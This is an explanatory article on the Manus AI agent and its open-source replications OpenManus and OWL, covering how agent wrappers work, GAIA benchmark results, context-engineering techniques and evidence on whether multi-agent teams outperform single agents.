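# OpenManus and OWL: the open-source replications of the Manus agent

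## What Manus was and why it was copied within days

Manus is an AI agent, a program that takes a task in ordinary language and works through it on a computer with little supervision. Butterfly Effect, a company that started in China and was then best known for the browser extension Monica, launched it on 6 March 2025. Manus ran on other companies' language models, mainly Anthropic's Claude, and only people with an invitation could use it. Programmers outside the company published a free imitation, OpenManus, the same day, and another, OWL, followed within days. Manus survived the copies, and Meta agreed to buy it that December, but Chinese regulators blocked the deal. The speed of the copying still raises the question of whether an agent's value lies in the model, which anyone can rent, or in what a company builds around it.

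### How an agent works

A language model such as Claude or OpenAI's GPT takes in text and generates more text. It cannot open a web page or save a spreadsheet on its own. A fairly ordinary piece of software around it, called the wrapper (research papers say scaffold or harness), turns it into an agent. The wrapper sends the model the task and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to do something like run a search or a few lines of Python. The wrapper runs the request, adds the result to the text and sends it all back for the model to generate the next step. This cycle, which programmers call a ReAct loop (short for reasoning and acting), repeats until the model gives a final answer.

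For example, a user might ask how many people enrolled in a 2018 clinical trial on acne and the bacterium *H. pylori*, according to the website of the US National Institutes of Health. The model might first call a web search tool, and the wrapper returns a list of links. The model then requests the page that looks like the trial's record, and the wrapper returns its text. The model finds the enrollment figure and answers "90".

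A model's context is all the input it receives at one step. Context has a maximum length, and whoever runs the agent pays for how much of it is used, so a fifty-step task can become expensive or exceed the limit. Agents that run code and browse the web usually do so in a sandbox, an isolated computer where a mistake can do little damage.

The acne question comes from GAIA, the benchmark Manus relied on to establish its reputation. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) presents 466 questions that are simple in concept but tedious to work through, each with one short correct answer that a program can mark. Level 1 questions need at most one tool and about five steps. Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and a mix of tools. Level 3 questions have no limit on steps or tools. One starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts and ends with the number of minutes that a member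 of the smaller-looking one's astronaut group spent in space. People answered 92% of the questions correctly, compared with 15% for GPT-4 with plugins in 2023.

Mialon and colleagues designed GAIA's questions to require no action on a website beyond clicking, so none involves uploading a file, posting a comment or booking a meeting. A good score is evidence that an agent can find information, but much weaker evidence that it can run errands, which was a large part of what Manus promised.

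### The launch and the benchmark claim

Butterfly Effect introduced Manus with a website and a video. In the video, the team gave Manus a compressed file of ten résumés and got back an Excel spreadsheet ranking and assessing the candidates (Liu, 2025, *New Chinese AI Agent Manus Is Said to Beat OpenAI's Deep Research*). The team also had Manus look for homes in safe New York neighborhoods with good schools and compare three stocks. The work ran in the cloud, so a user could log off and come back to the result. Wu's article *Manus*, for the Chinese outlet Jiemian, puts the launch on the evening of 5 March, but the date usually given is 6 March.

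Hardly anyone could try Manus. Zhang Tao, who led the product, admitted setting aside only "demo-level server resources", and invitation codes soon appeared for resale. ChinaTalk's *Manus* (2025) reported asking prices of 50,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $14,000) but expressed doubt that anyone had paid that much. About two million people joined the waiting list within a week, according to the profile of co-founder Yichao "Peak" Ji by Innovators Under 35, a list of young inventors.

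The claim that drew the most attention was about GAIA. Manus (2025) announced the best results yet at all three levels, ahead of Deep Research, the agent that OpenAI had released a month earlier to search the web and write reports. The company said it had tested Manus in standard mode, in the same configuration that its users got. It took OpenAI's figures from OpenAI's own announcement. These are the scores that Manus published, with one attempt per question for its own agent and for OpenAI's:

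| GAIA level | Manus | OpenAI Deep Research | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.5% | 74.3% | 67.9% |
| 2 | 70.1% | 69.1% | 67.4% |
| 3 | 57.7% | 47.6% | 42.3% |

Manus's lead is large on the easiest and hardest questions but only one point on those in the middle. The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open-source technology* (2025) pointed out that the company's bar chart made the lead look bigger by starting at 30% instead of zero, and that outsiders could hardly check the numbers while the company revealed so little about the system. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists Manus's 86.5%, which is its score on level 1 alone, beside other agents' scores for the whole benchmark, including 67.36% for Deep Research.

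### What was inside

The secrecy lasted about four days. By 10 March, Jian Liao, a developer building his own browser agent, had obtained the code from Manus's sandbox. He reported that Manus appeared to be Claude Sonnet with 29 tools and Browser Use, an open-source package that lets a model operate a web browser.

Ji replied publicly and confirmed most of it. He said Manus used Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1 and several fine-tuned versions of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models (fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples). His team was already testing the newer Sonnet 3.7. The sandbox code only received commands from the agents, so Liao had not obtained the part that did the planning.

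Ji described the planning as the distinctive part. Manus was a multi-agent system, meaning that its wrapper divided a task among several model instances with different roles. The user talked only to an executor agent, which could not see the details of the planner and knowledge agents working behind it. Ji said the split kept each agent's context short. He also said that Manus would not exist without open-source software, and he promised that the company would release "quite a few good things" in return.

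KrASIA's *5 things to know about Manus, the AI agent everyone's debating*, which drew on online discussions and technical breakdowns, gave a more elaborate description at the time. In its account, a planning agent ran Monte Carlo tree search (a method of exploring many possible sequences of moves, used in game-playing programs) and a validation agent tested the results. Neither agent appears in Ji's reply as The Decoder reported it, so both are best treated as unconfirmed.

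The fine-tuned Qwen models deserve more attention than they got. Developers copying Manus could pay to use Claude and download Browser Use for free, but they could not simply download these models, because Butterfly Effect had released neither code nor model weights (Rai, Zhu and Chan, 2025, *China's Manus follows DeepSeek in challenging U.S. AI lead*). Ji seems to have thought that this kind of training mattered. Clem Delangue, the head of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, relayed a conversation with him in a post on the site. Ji suggested that models may be weak at agent work less because they lack ability than because of how developers train them to respond. Some open models learn to answer even complex questions in a single reply because chatbot users like that, but an agent's model has to take one step and wait. Ji did not make clear how much of Manus's work the Qwen models did.

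### "Just a wrapper"

Once the components were public, people argued about whether they amounted to anything substantial. "Wrapper" was already an insult for products that put a thin layer of software over someone else's model, and the Chinese press used "shell" in the same way.

Zvi Mowshowitz was the harshest of the prominent critics. In *AI #107*, an issue of his newsletter, he found "very little there there in that Claude wrapper". He wrote that Manus was slow and glitchy, lost money on each task and had no guardrails, and that its makers had tuned it to the few uses that would impress influencers. He argued that other companies could have shown something similar but held back because it did not work well enough yet and they expected the big laboratories to overtake whatever they built.

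Some testers' reports support him. The AI entrepreneur Alexander Doria ran into error messages and infinite loops. A TechCrunch reporter saw Manus crash while ordering a sandwich and got broken links for flights, and Axios' *New Chinese AI agent draws DeepSeek comparison* (2025) described him as disappointed. Yiran Chen, an engineering professor at Duke University, told Rai and colleagues that Manus was "a half-finished product".

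The best defense of Manus conceded nearly all of this. In Hyperdimensional's *Why Manus Matters*, the policy researcher Dean Ball wrote that he could see no deep technical insight in Manus. He watched it lose track of one task and fall into a loop in another, but it was still the best general computer-using agent he had tried. On its first attempt, it completed every step except payment in booking a train ticket on Amtrak's website, a task OpenAI's rival agent Operator had consistently struggled with. He was impressed that the models had been good enough for this all along and that, as far as he knew, nobody had shown it publicly. Ball acknowledged that he had tried only a couple of prompts. He also said he would choose Deep Research over Manus "any day" for research. That preference is hard to reconcile with the GAIA table, since GAIA measures something much closer to research than to buying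 train tickets.

Shawn Wang, who organizes conferences for AI engineers, went further than Ball. He said on a ChinaTalk podcast that opinion of wrappers had almost flipped, and that people now saw the model as the commodity and everything on top of it as the main value. Butterfly Effect's founder, Xiao Hong, had been saying something similar to investors since 2023. He told them that if you can perfect the shell, "that's still a big deal".

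Ball and Mowshowitz largely agree about what Manus was, but they disagree about how much credit a company earns for assembling known parts and shipping them before they are ready, which no benchmark will settle. The word "wrapper" covered both the code around the model and the product layer, meaning the hosting, interface, reliability, billing and support that a paying customer expects. Much of what testers complained about in March, the slowness and the crashes, was at least partly a problem with the product layer, and Rai and colleagues attributed it to a probable shortage of computing power. A programmer copying Manus could ignore the product layer.

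### The copies

Developers had done something similar a month earlier. In early February 2025, just after OpenAI released Deep Research, a team at Hugging Face gave itself 24 hours to build an open version, which it named Open Deep Research. Gulati (2025) recorded the launch on the day it happened, in *My Notes on Open Deep Researcher*. The team borrowed a text browser and a file reader from Microsoft's agent framework, Magentic-One, and had the model write its actions as code, because one piece of code can do the work of several tool calls. Writing actions as code cut the number of steps by about 30%, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face works to replicate OpenAI's Deep Research capabilities*. Open Deep Research scored 55% on GAIA, compared with 67% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 46% for Magentic-One.

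So with a day's work on the wrapper, the team got most of the way to OpenAI's score. The wrapper was open, but the model behind the 55% was o1, OpenAI's closed model, according to the team's announcement on Hugging Face. The Decoder had described the copy as running on open-source models.

OpenManus came out on 6 March, the day Manus launched, according to the *OpenManus* entry in Jimmy Song's online catalog of open-source AI software. Its makers belonged to the team behind MetaGPT, an established open-source framework for multi-agent systems, so they already had relevant experience. In the project's public description, *OpenManus*, Liang, Xiang and colleagues said that they had launched a prototype within three hours and called it "a simple implementation". They described Manus as incredible, but advertised that OpenManus "can achieve any idea without an Invite Code".

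OpenManus was public about four days before Liao's report and Ji's reply, so its first version cannot have drawn on either. Its developers had only what everyone else had, which was the video and a gallery on the Manus website where visitors could replay finished tasks step by step. One early user told Rai and colleagues that Manus wrote a task list, worked through it item by item and fixed problems as they came up. For someone who already builds agents, that description is most of a specification. An industry expert in Shanghai told Wu that the technical barrier was not particularly high and that similar ideas had been around since Auto-GPT, an early attempt at a general agent, two years before. OpenManus reproduced what Manus appeared to do, but its developers had no means of knowing that afternoon whether it did so in the same way or as well.

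The early copies of Manus came from open-source developers, although KrASIA had warned that it might be easy for large competitors such as OpenAI and Google to replicate. CAMEL-AI, a research community that had long studied how agents divide work among themselves, built OWL. Similar projects included LangManus, AgenticSeek and Suna. OWL was still used as a point of comparison in October 2025, when the technical report *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025) compared a new agent on GAIA with seven open-source systems, including OWL and Open Deep Research but not OpenManus.

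## How OpenManus works and what it left out

Xinbin Liang and Jinyu Xiang were the core authors of OpenManus, working with Zhaoyang Yu, Jiayi Zhang and Sirui Hong, all from MetaGPT. They created its page on GitHub, the code-hosting site, at 14:08 UTC on 6 March 2025. About an hour later, the whole project came to 44 kilobytes, less than most photographs. On launch day the team wrote that it had built OpenManus within three hours, but later said only that it had launched a prototype in that time. The timestamps can't confirm how long the work took, since it may have begun before the page existed, but the program's small size makes the three-hour claim easy to believe.

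The team also posted a list of its remaining work: better planning, live demos, replays of finished tasks, models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, and comprehensive benchmarks. The list is a rough summary of what OpenManus lacked compared with Manus.

### The four layers

The code has four layers, and each inherits everything from the one below. In a copy of the code on Hugging Face, the lowest layer, BaseAgent, holds the memory (a list of all messages so far), the agent's state (idle, running, finished or error) and the loop that repeats the steps. ReActAgent adds only a few lines, which divide each step into thinking and acting. ToolCallAgent implements the thinking by sending the model the memory and a description of every tool, then reading the tool calls out of the reply. It implements the acting by running those calls and adding the results to memory.

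The top layer, called Manus, is the agent that people use. It supplies the prompts, the tools and a limit of 20 steps. The early version had five tools: Python, Google search, a web browser, a file saver and Terminate, which ends the run. A later version, also copied to Hugging Face, replaces the file saver with a text editor and searches through the browser tool. It can also ask the user a question or use outside tools through MCP, a common standard for connecting tools to models.

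Without the logging and error handling, a run of the later version goes like this:

```
put the user's request in memory
repeat until 20 steps have passed or the state is FINISHED:

    THINK
    add the "what next?" prompt to memory
    send the model the system prompt, memory and tool list
    add the model's reply to memory

    ACT
    for each tool call in the reply:
        run the tool
        add the first 10,000 characters of its result to memory
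        if the tool was Terminate, set the state to FINISHED

    if the newest message matches two earlier replies:
        add "try a different strategy" to the next prompt
```

The limits are meant to stop an agent from running up a bill indefinitely. The early version didn't cap the length of results, so one long web page could take up much of the context.

To end a run, the model has to call Terminate and report success or failure. If it replies in plain text instead, the loop prompts it for another step. This is awkward for models trained to answer a question and stop. On 10 April the developers added a line to the prompt reminding the model that it could use Terminate at any point.

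The check for repetition works only when the model replies without using a tool. It compares the newest message in memory with the model's earlier replies, but after a tool call the newest message is the tool's result, so the comparison finds no match. An agent could click the same dead button 15 times without triggering the check.

### One request, step by step

*从 OpenManus 看 Agent 智能体实现及概念辨析*, a developer's post on the Chinese cloud platform Volcengine, is the best record of OpenManus at work. It follows a single failed request through the code as it stood in early April 2025. The developer had first tried a paid model from DeepSeek, but a few test runs used more than a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). He switched to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba that he could run on two of his own graphics cards, and asked OpenManus, in eight Chinese characters, to predict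 tomorrow's temperature.

The first context was 1,768 tokens long. It began with a system prompt that introduced the model as "OpenManus, an all-capable AI assistant", followed by long descriptions of that version's four tools. The browser tool alone had 16 possible actions. The request came next, followed by the prompt that the wrapper adds at each step, with instructions to pick the most suitable tool, break complex tasks into parts and explain the results.

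| Step | The model's tool call | What came back into the context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for "tomorrow's weather forecast" | One result, a Google help page about weather data |
| 2 | Go back | Confirmation that the browser had gone back |
| 3 | Open weather.com | Confirmation, plus the title of a forecast page for Dongcheng, a district of Beijing |
| 4 | Extract tomorrow's temperature from the page | A statement that the page did not give one |
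| 5 | Scroll down 500 pixels | Nothing, because the developer stopped the run |

Once the browser was in use, the wrapper replaced its usual prompt with one that gave the page's address and title and explained how to click, type and scroll. The new prompt also had a place for a screenshot, which stayed empty, probably because QwQ-32B could not read images.

The run went wrong at step 4. To extract something from a page, the wrapper sends the page's text and the goal to the model in a separate request, and only the answer goes back into the main context. This page's text opened with menus and a long list of links for different countries, and OpenManus cut it off partway through the link for Ecuador, before the forecast. The model correctly answered that the text contained no temperature, but the main loop then treated this as true of the whole page. The model's reasoning was that the page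 might cover only today's weather and that scrolling could help. But scrolling would mainly have changed the screenshot, which the model wasn't receiving.

OpenManus might have recovered if the developer hadn't given up after 5 of the 20 steps. One run with a fairly small model also can't show how often it fails. GPT-4o can read images and might have found the temperature in the screenshot. But any model would have received the same truncated text in step 4, with no warning that anything was missing. OpenManus also had no tool for finding out where the user was. When the developer put the same question to Yuanbao, Tencent's chatbot, it asked for his location and gave him a detailed forecast.

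By the fifth step, the model had processed a total of about 14,000 input tokens, because each request repeats everything before it. The developer estimated that using an agent increased token use about tenfold.

### The optional planner

The basic loop has no step for writing down a plan, so any plan the model has exists only in what it has written so far.

OpenManus has a separate mode, PlanningFlow, that plans first. *Chapter 5* of an online tutorial on the code explains that PlanningFlow prompts the model to turn the goal into a list of steps. It then gives an agent one step at a time and returns the collected results, sometimes with a summary. The model manages the list through a planning tool with commands to create a plan, update it and mark a step's progress, according to the copy of that tool on Hugging Face. Users can also add a second agent for data analysis, which is off by default.

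This is much closer than the basic loop to what Ji described in March, when he said that Manus kept its planner separate from its executor. OpenManus's developers trusted this part least, labeling it the "unstable version" on launch day and later the "unstable multi-agent version". Most people ran the basic loop, which lacked the separation that Ji considered distinctive.

### What the three hours bought

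Most of the difficult parts already existed. They included Browser Use and a demonstration program from Anthropic in which Claude controls a computer. Liang and colleagues thanked both projects for "providing basic support". They could also draw on their experience with MetaGPT. The sample settings use GPT-4o for both text and images, and users pay OpenAI for it through their own accounts.

Even the method of calling tools was old for the field. The Volcengine developer wrote that he had done the same thing two years earlier, on a customer service project for a French client, by giving ChatGPT 3.5 a list of functions and running whichever one it chose. He thought the models had become much stronger since then but the technique had not changed.

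The team had to write the loop, the prompts and the code that presents existing software to the model as tools. Somebody who had never built an agent would have needed far longer than an afternoon. OpenManus left out most of what a Manus customer would notice. It ran from a command line on the user's own computer, with no website where someone could hand over a task, log off and return to a finished spreadsheet. Juejin's *如何构建现代Agent以OpenManus为例*, a walkthrough of the later code, shows that it ran Python in a separate process with a default time limit of five seconds. The time limit stops a runaway program, but this setup offers much weaker protection than Manus's separate virtual machine.

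### How Manus handled the same loop

Manus is built around the same cycle of model, tool and result. Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, took that cycle for granted and described how his team decides what the model reads at each turn. He called the work an experimental science and said the team had rebuilt its framework four times. The post appeared on 18 July, more than four months after Manus launched, so some of what it describes may not have existed when OpenManus's developers were studying the videos.

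Ji's team considered training its own model on open-source foundations. He decided against it because he had trained models from scratch at his previous company, and GPT-3 made them irrelevant overnight. Working on the context instead let the team ship improvements in hours rather than weeks and switch to better models as they came out. This seems slightly inconsistent with the fine-tuned Qwen models Ji mentioned in March, but a company can fine-tune a few helper models and still use another company's model as its main one.

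Ji cared most about how often Manus could reuse work the model had already done. A model processes its entire input before it generates anything. If a request begins with exactly the same text as the previous one, the provider can reuse the stored calculations (the KV-cache) for that part and charge less. For Claude Sonnet, Ji gave prices of $0.30 per million cached tokens and $3 per million uncached ones. Manus took in about 100 tokens for every token it produced, so this discount applied to most of its bill.

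Suppose a task takes 50 steps, about the average number of tool calls that Ji reported, and each step adds 1,000 tokens to the context. The model then reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and so on, for a total of 1.275 million. The input costs about $3.80 without caching, or about $0.52 if the provider charges the full price only for the 1,000 new tokens at each step.

The saving is easy to lose, because changing a single token invalidates the cache from that point on. Ji warned against the common mistake of putting the current time, down to the second, at the top of the prompt. He recommended adding to the context and never editing what is already there. OpenManus largely follows this rule by accident. Its memory is a plain list that it keeps adding messages to, and its system prompt stays the same throughout a run.

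A model offered too many tools chooses badly among them, but removing some partway through a task invalidates the cache, because tool descriptions sit near the start of the context. It also confuses the model, because the context still includes its earlier use of the removed tools. Ji therefore had Manus keep every description in place and block certain choices as the model generates its reply. The names of all the browser tools begin with "browser_" and those of the command-line tools with "shell_", so Manus can restrict the model to one group by fixing the first few characters of the tool's name. OpenManus had only five tools of its own, so it had little need for this.

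OpenManus could have adopted Manus's approach to memory, though. Ji wrote that a context window of 128,000 tokens is often too small for real tasks, and that models tend to get worse well before they reach the limit. Manus therefore treats the files in its sandbox as an extension of the context. It can drop the text of a web page if it keeps the address, or the contents of a document if it keeps the file's location, and the model can fetch either one again. Ji reasoned that nobody can predict which detail will matter ten steps later, so any compression that can't be undone is a risk. OpenManus's cut at 10,000 characters can't be undone in this way, because it keeps no copy of the rest. The weather forecast was lost in a different cut, in the extraction request, but it illustrates Ji's point.

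The to-do list that early users noticed in Manus is also meant to keep the model focused on its goal. On complex tasks, Manus tends to create a file called todo.md and rewrite it as it checks off items. Over the course of 50 tool calls, a model can drift from the original goal, which by then is far back in the context. Rewriting the list puts the goal and the remaining work at the end of the context, where the model is more likely to use them. OpenManus's browser prompt only instructs the model to remember its progress, without restating the goal. Even with such a list, OpenManus would struggle with long tasks, because it usually makes one tool call per step and would reach its 20-step limit well before finishing a typical Manus task.

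Ji also advised leaving failed actions and error messages in the context, since a model that can see a mistake is less likely to repeat it. OpenManus does this too. When a tool fails, the wrapper records the error as the tool's result and continues. But a context full of similar entries can lead a model to keep repeating the same actions, as Manus often did when reviewing a batch of 20 résumés. Ji's team added small variations in wording and format to prevent this, whereas OpenManus uses the same templates every time.

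Some observers thought there was a deeper difference in how the two agents act. Juejin's *从ReAct到CodeAct再到OpenManus,解析Manus背后的技术* concluded from Ji's early remarks that Manus drew on CodeAct, a method also used in Open Deep Research, in which the model writes its actions as code. In OpenManus, Python is one tool among several. By July, however, Ji was describing the model's output at each step as "usually a structured function call", which is also how OpenManus works.

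All of these techniques are easy to copy once explained, and Ji published them so that others could. But the OpenManus team could not have repeated the testing behind them in an afternoon, since Ji said it had involved millions of users. In December, Schmid (2025) reported in a follow-up to Ji's post, also titled *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, that Manus's wrapper had evolved further to deal with coordination between agents and with "context rot", the decline in a model's performance as its context fills up.

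### Popularity and later work

OpenManus became one of the most popular agent projects on GitHub. By spring 2026, Liang and colleagues' repository had 55,552 stars, which users add to projects much like bookmarks. Stars indicate interest, but a person can add one without running the program.

Evidence of OpenManus's quality is harder to find. Searches turn up no GAIA score for it, so there is no good way to compare it with the figures Manus published for itself.

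OpenManus kept developing for a while. Its developers held a hackathon based on it in early April 2025, and the repository later moved to an organization called FoundationAgents. By spring 2026 the project had a set of tests and a separate program for running the agent in a sandbox, and its slogan was still "OpenManus is Coming".

The most ambitious follow-up is OpenManus-RL, which Liang and colleagues announced as a joint project with researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It aims to train models to work better as agents, instead of improving the wrapper around them. Butterfly Effect had roughly the same goal when it fine-tuned Qwen models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. GRPO, the only method the announcement names, compares several attempts at the same task and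 favors those that beat the group's average. SourcePulse's *OpenManus-RL by OpenManus* describes a plan to develop the project in public and share data and trained models for GAIA and another agent benchmark, AgentBench. The project had 4,082 stars about a year after it began, a small fraction of the three-hour prototype's total.

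## How OWL divides the work among agents

CAMEL-AI put planning at the center of OWL, whereas OpenManus's developers left it to an optional mode that they labeled unstable. In 2023, the group published CAMEL, an early system in which language models with different roles worked on tasks by exchanging messages. OWL is short for "optimized workforce learning", and the learning takes place in the planner.

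### A trained planner and replaceable workers

*JoyAgent-JDGenie*, a technical report from the Chinese retailer JD.com, describes OWL as a general planner that directs specialized workers. The planner breaks a task into subtasks and is meant to work in any field. CAMEL-AI calls this arrangement Workforce.

CAMEL-AI trains only the planner. The planner's model first learns to imitate example trajectories (step-by-step records of an agent's work), then improves through reinforcement learning, as in OpenManus-RL. Focusing on the planner makes sense because it stays the same from one field to the next. A developer who wanted OWL to answer questions about hospital records could add a worker that searches the hospital's database, without retraining anything.

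In an invented example in the style of GAIA, a user attaches a spreadsheet of a bookshop's sales and asks how many of the copies sold were of books by authors born in Norway. The worker roles below come from a similar system that Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) built at JD.com and describe in *OxyGent*, and OWL's may differ in detail.

| Agent | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The question and the file | Three subtasks |
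| Document worker | The spreadsheet and a request for authors and sales | 40 authors, with the copies sold for each |
| Web worker | The 40 names and a request for birthplaces | 40 birthplaces, including Oslo for Jo Nesbø and Kalundborg, Denmark, for Sigrid Undset |
| Coding worker | Both lists and a request for the total | 212 |
| Planner | The total | The answer, "212" |

In this example the web worker never sees the original question, so the total depends on how the planner words the request. Undset was a Norwegian novelist born in Denmark. If the planner had asked which authors were Norwegian, the worker would have correctly included her, and the total would have been wrong. A single loop like OpenManus's keeps the user's question in its context throughout, but that context must also hold the spreadsheet and whatever the agent reads on the web.

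In *AIME*, ByteDance researchers Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted this loss of context among the main weaknesses of planner-and-worker systems. They also argued that the planner typically can't adjust a failing plan until the workers finish, and that workers with fixed roles get stuck when a task needs a tool none of them has. They were promoting a rival system, and they criticized the general design rather than OWL in particular.

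### What OWL scored

*JoyAgent-JDGenie* lists OWL at 69.1% on GAIA and gives its models as "Claude-3-7 etc." The score is for the validation set, the 165 GAIA questions whose answers are public. The percentages for each level convert into whole questions:

| GAIA level | Correct answers | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 53 | 84.9% |
| 2 | 58 | 86 | 67.4% |
| 3 | 11 | 26 | 42.3% |
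| All | 114 | 165 | 69.1% |

This score is probably weak evidence about the trained planner. Outside developers can't download Claude's weights and train it as described above, so OWL most likely reached 69.1% by dividing the work among commercial models.

An earlier version, OWL-roleplaying, scored 58.18% on the same questions, or 96 correct answers. Soni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers*, compared it with their own OpenHands-Versa, a single agent that scored 64.24% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two systems also had different tools, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of having several agents. OWL-roleplaying could run Python programs but had no command line and couldn't edit files, so it had to rewrite a whole program to change one line.

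On 22 July 2025 a later entry, OWL++ with GPT-4.1, had a score of 60.8% on GAIA's public leaderboard. Hu and colleagues described it as the strongest open-source method at the time. The leaderboard uses GAIA's other 301 questions, the test set, whose answers are secret, so the lower score doesn't mean that OWL had got worse.

Agents tend to score lower on the test set than on the validation set. JoyAgent dropped from 75.2% on validation to 67.1% on the test. OpenHands-Versa dropped from 64.24% to 51.16%, even though it used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4, for the test. Some of the gap may come from developers tuning their agents on validation questions, whose answers they can check. The two sets are easy to confuse. Shi and colleagues reported OWL's 69.1% as a "public test set" result, but it is almost certainly the validation score.

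### Whether a team beats a single agent

JD.com's researchers compared single-agent and multi-agent setups in two systems and got opposite results. In *JoyAgent-JDGenie*, a single agent running a basic ReAct loop scored 71.5%. A planner with one retrieval worker scored 69.9%, and adding a worker for logic and code raised that to 70.3%. Hu and colleagues saw OxyGent rise from 36.2% to 42.2% when they replaced a single agent with several. Their percentages are consistent with the 301 test questions, so the two systems' scores aren't comparable, but the setups within each system can still be compared.

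| GAIA level | JoyAgent, single | JoyAgent, team of three | OxyGent, single | OxyGent, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.9% | 81.1% | 61.3% | 62.4% |
| 2 | 75.6% | 74.4% | 29.6% | 35.8% |
| 3 | 30.8% | 34.6% | 10.2% | 24.5% |
| All | 71.5% | 70.3% | 36.2% | 42.2% |

The results by level differ less than the totals do. Both teams did best relative to the single agent on Level 3, where the single agent was weakest, and neither gained much on Level 1.

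JoyAgent's differences are tiny, though. The single agent answered 118 of 165 questions correctly and the team of three answered 116. The report claims that teams significantly improve results on Level 3, but the team of three got 9 of the 26 questions right and the single agent got 8. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-5 with web search 64 times on every validation question, and their 95% confidence interval for Level 3 was still 28% to 60%. A difference of one question is therefore meaningless. OxyGent's gain of 18 questions, seven of them on Level 3, is harder to dismiss.

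JoyAgent's teams did much worse when they included an agent that operated a web browser, scoring 52.7% in one arrangement and 58.8% in another. Teamwork may not be the only cause, because the single agent had every tool except the browser, and browsers cause problems of their own. Soni and colleagues found that CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out programs, often blocked their agent when it opened a search engine in a browser, so they gave it a direct search service instead.

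### What might reconcile the results

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) treats the choice as a trade-off. A single agent incurs an "attention tax" as its context grows, and a team incurs a "handoff tax" whenever one agent passes work to another. The paper measures both on a ledger-reconciliation task and uses them to predict how long the task must be before splitting it up is worthwhile. This would explain why teams look best on Level 3, which has the longest questions. Ji gave a similar reason for splitting up Manus.

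In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, with a matched limit on total steps. Teams tended to help when the single agent solved fewer than about 45% of the tasks and to hurt when it solved more. Their rule correctly predicts both cases here, since OxyGent's single agent was below that threshold and JoyAgent's was well above it.

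The results also depended on the kind of task. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%, because its agents could research news, company filings and operations at the same time. On a planning task in Minecraft, the same kind of team lowered the score from 56.8% to 28.2%. A single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and crafted the item. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, even though every agent could already see the inventory.

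Some GAIA questions can be split among workers, and others have to be answered in sequence. Several workers could look up 40 birthplaces in parallel, but they have to identify the astronaut in a photograph before they can find that astronaut's time in space.

The 45% figure may be unreliable. Kim and colleagues got it by dividing two numbers from a regression, 0.040 (the estimated benefit of adding agents) and 0.236 (the rate at which that benefit shrinks as the single agent's score rises). The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true crossing point could be far from 45%. The figure also fits their own data poorly in the case most like OWL on GAIA. On BrowseComp-Plus, a web research benchmark, the single agent scored only 31.8%, but a team with a coordinator scored almost the same.

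Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, pointed out a statistical problem with this sort of comparison. When a single agent scores low by bad luck, any team looks like an improvement, so gains seem to shrink as the starting score rises even if the agent's ability has no effect on them. The comparison of GAIA levels above has the same problem.

They tested the rule on simulated customer service conversations, with a limit on how much text each system could generate. In the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Without the limit, it tied at best, using 5.5 times as many tokens. The team was at a disadvantage because its planner never received the descriptions of the tools that its database worker used. Any system that separates planning from tools, as OWL does, has to avoid that problem.

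*Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the advantage of teams over single agents shrinks as models get better at handling long contexts and using tools. JoyAgent mainly used Claude Sonnet 4, while OxyGent combined the older DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so OxyGent's team may have benefited from mixing models as well as from dividing the work.

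The results of Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, make this explanation less convincing. Starace tested five newer models on Levels 1 and 2. On Level 2, a team of a planner, an actor and a rater beat a ReAct agent when both ran on Anthropic's models, but not when they ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable of the Anthropic models, gained the most from the more structured designs. Its best and worst designs scored 28 points apart after Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault.

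The tools differed here too, since Starace's ReAct agent had a web browser and the designs with a planner had a search tool. JoyAgent also did badly with a browser, so the browser might account for part of both results, but it doesn't explain why only the Anthropic models did better with the team.

Planning may matter more than the number of agents. Using several agents instead of one helped OxyGent answer 18 more questions correctly, and when Hu and colleagues added dynamic planning to that team of agents, it answered another 30 correctly. All but one of the 30 were on Level 2. This gives some support to CAMEL-AI's decision to concentrate on the planner, although OxyGent used a different planning method and its developers tested it only by adding it to an existing team.

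### The cost of extra attempts

JoyAgent's best result, 75.2%, came from running both the single agent and the team of three on each question. A separate critic model then compared their work and gave the final answer. This combination got six more questions right than the single agent alone, but did at least twice as much work.

Extra attempts can raise a score without any teamwork. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a model that answered once. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could answer several times and combine the results. In one study, single answers were right 67.0% of the time on average, and a debate among five agents raised this to 71.5%. But a majority vote on the five agents' answers from before the debate scored 74.7%, so the discussion lowered the score.

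Unlike those debaters, who have all read the same question and can't add information by discussing it, one of OWL's workers can return with a birthplace or a sales figure that the planner didn't have. It is still unclear whether this justifies the handoffs, because none of these studies compared OWL with a single agent that had the same models, tools and token budget.

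## How much comes from the model and how much from the wrapper

A few developers rebuilt Manus's wrapper in an afternoon, which suggested that the wrapper contributes little and that whatever makes Manus good must come from the model.

The argument's premise is only partly true. The OpenManus team rebuilt the basic loop but not Manus's planner, context techniques or fine-tuned models, and no GAIA score shows that the copy works as well as the original.

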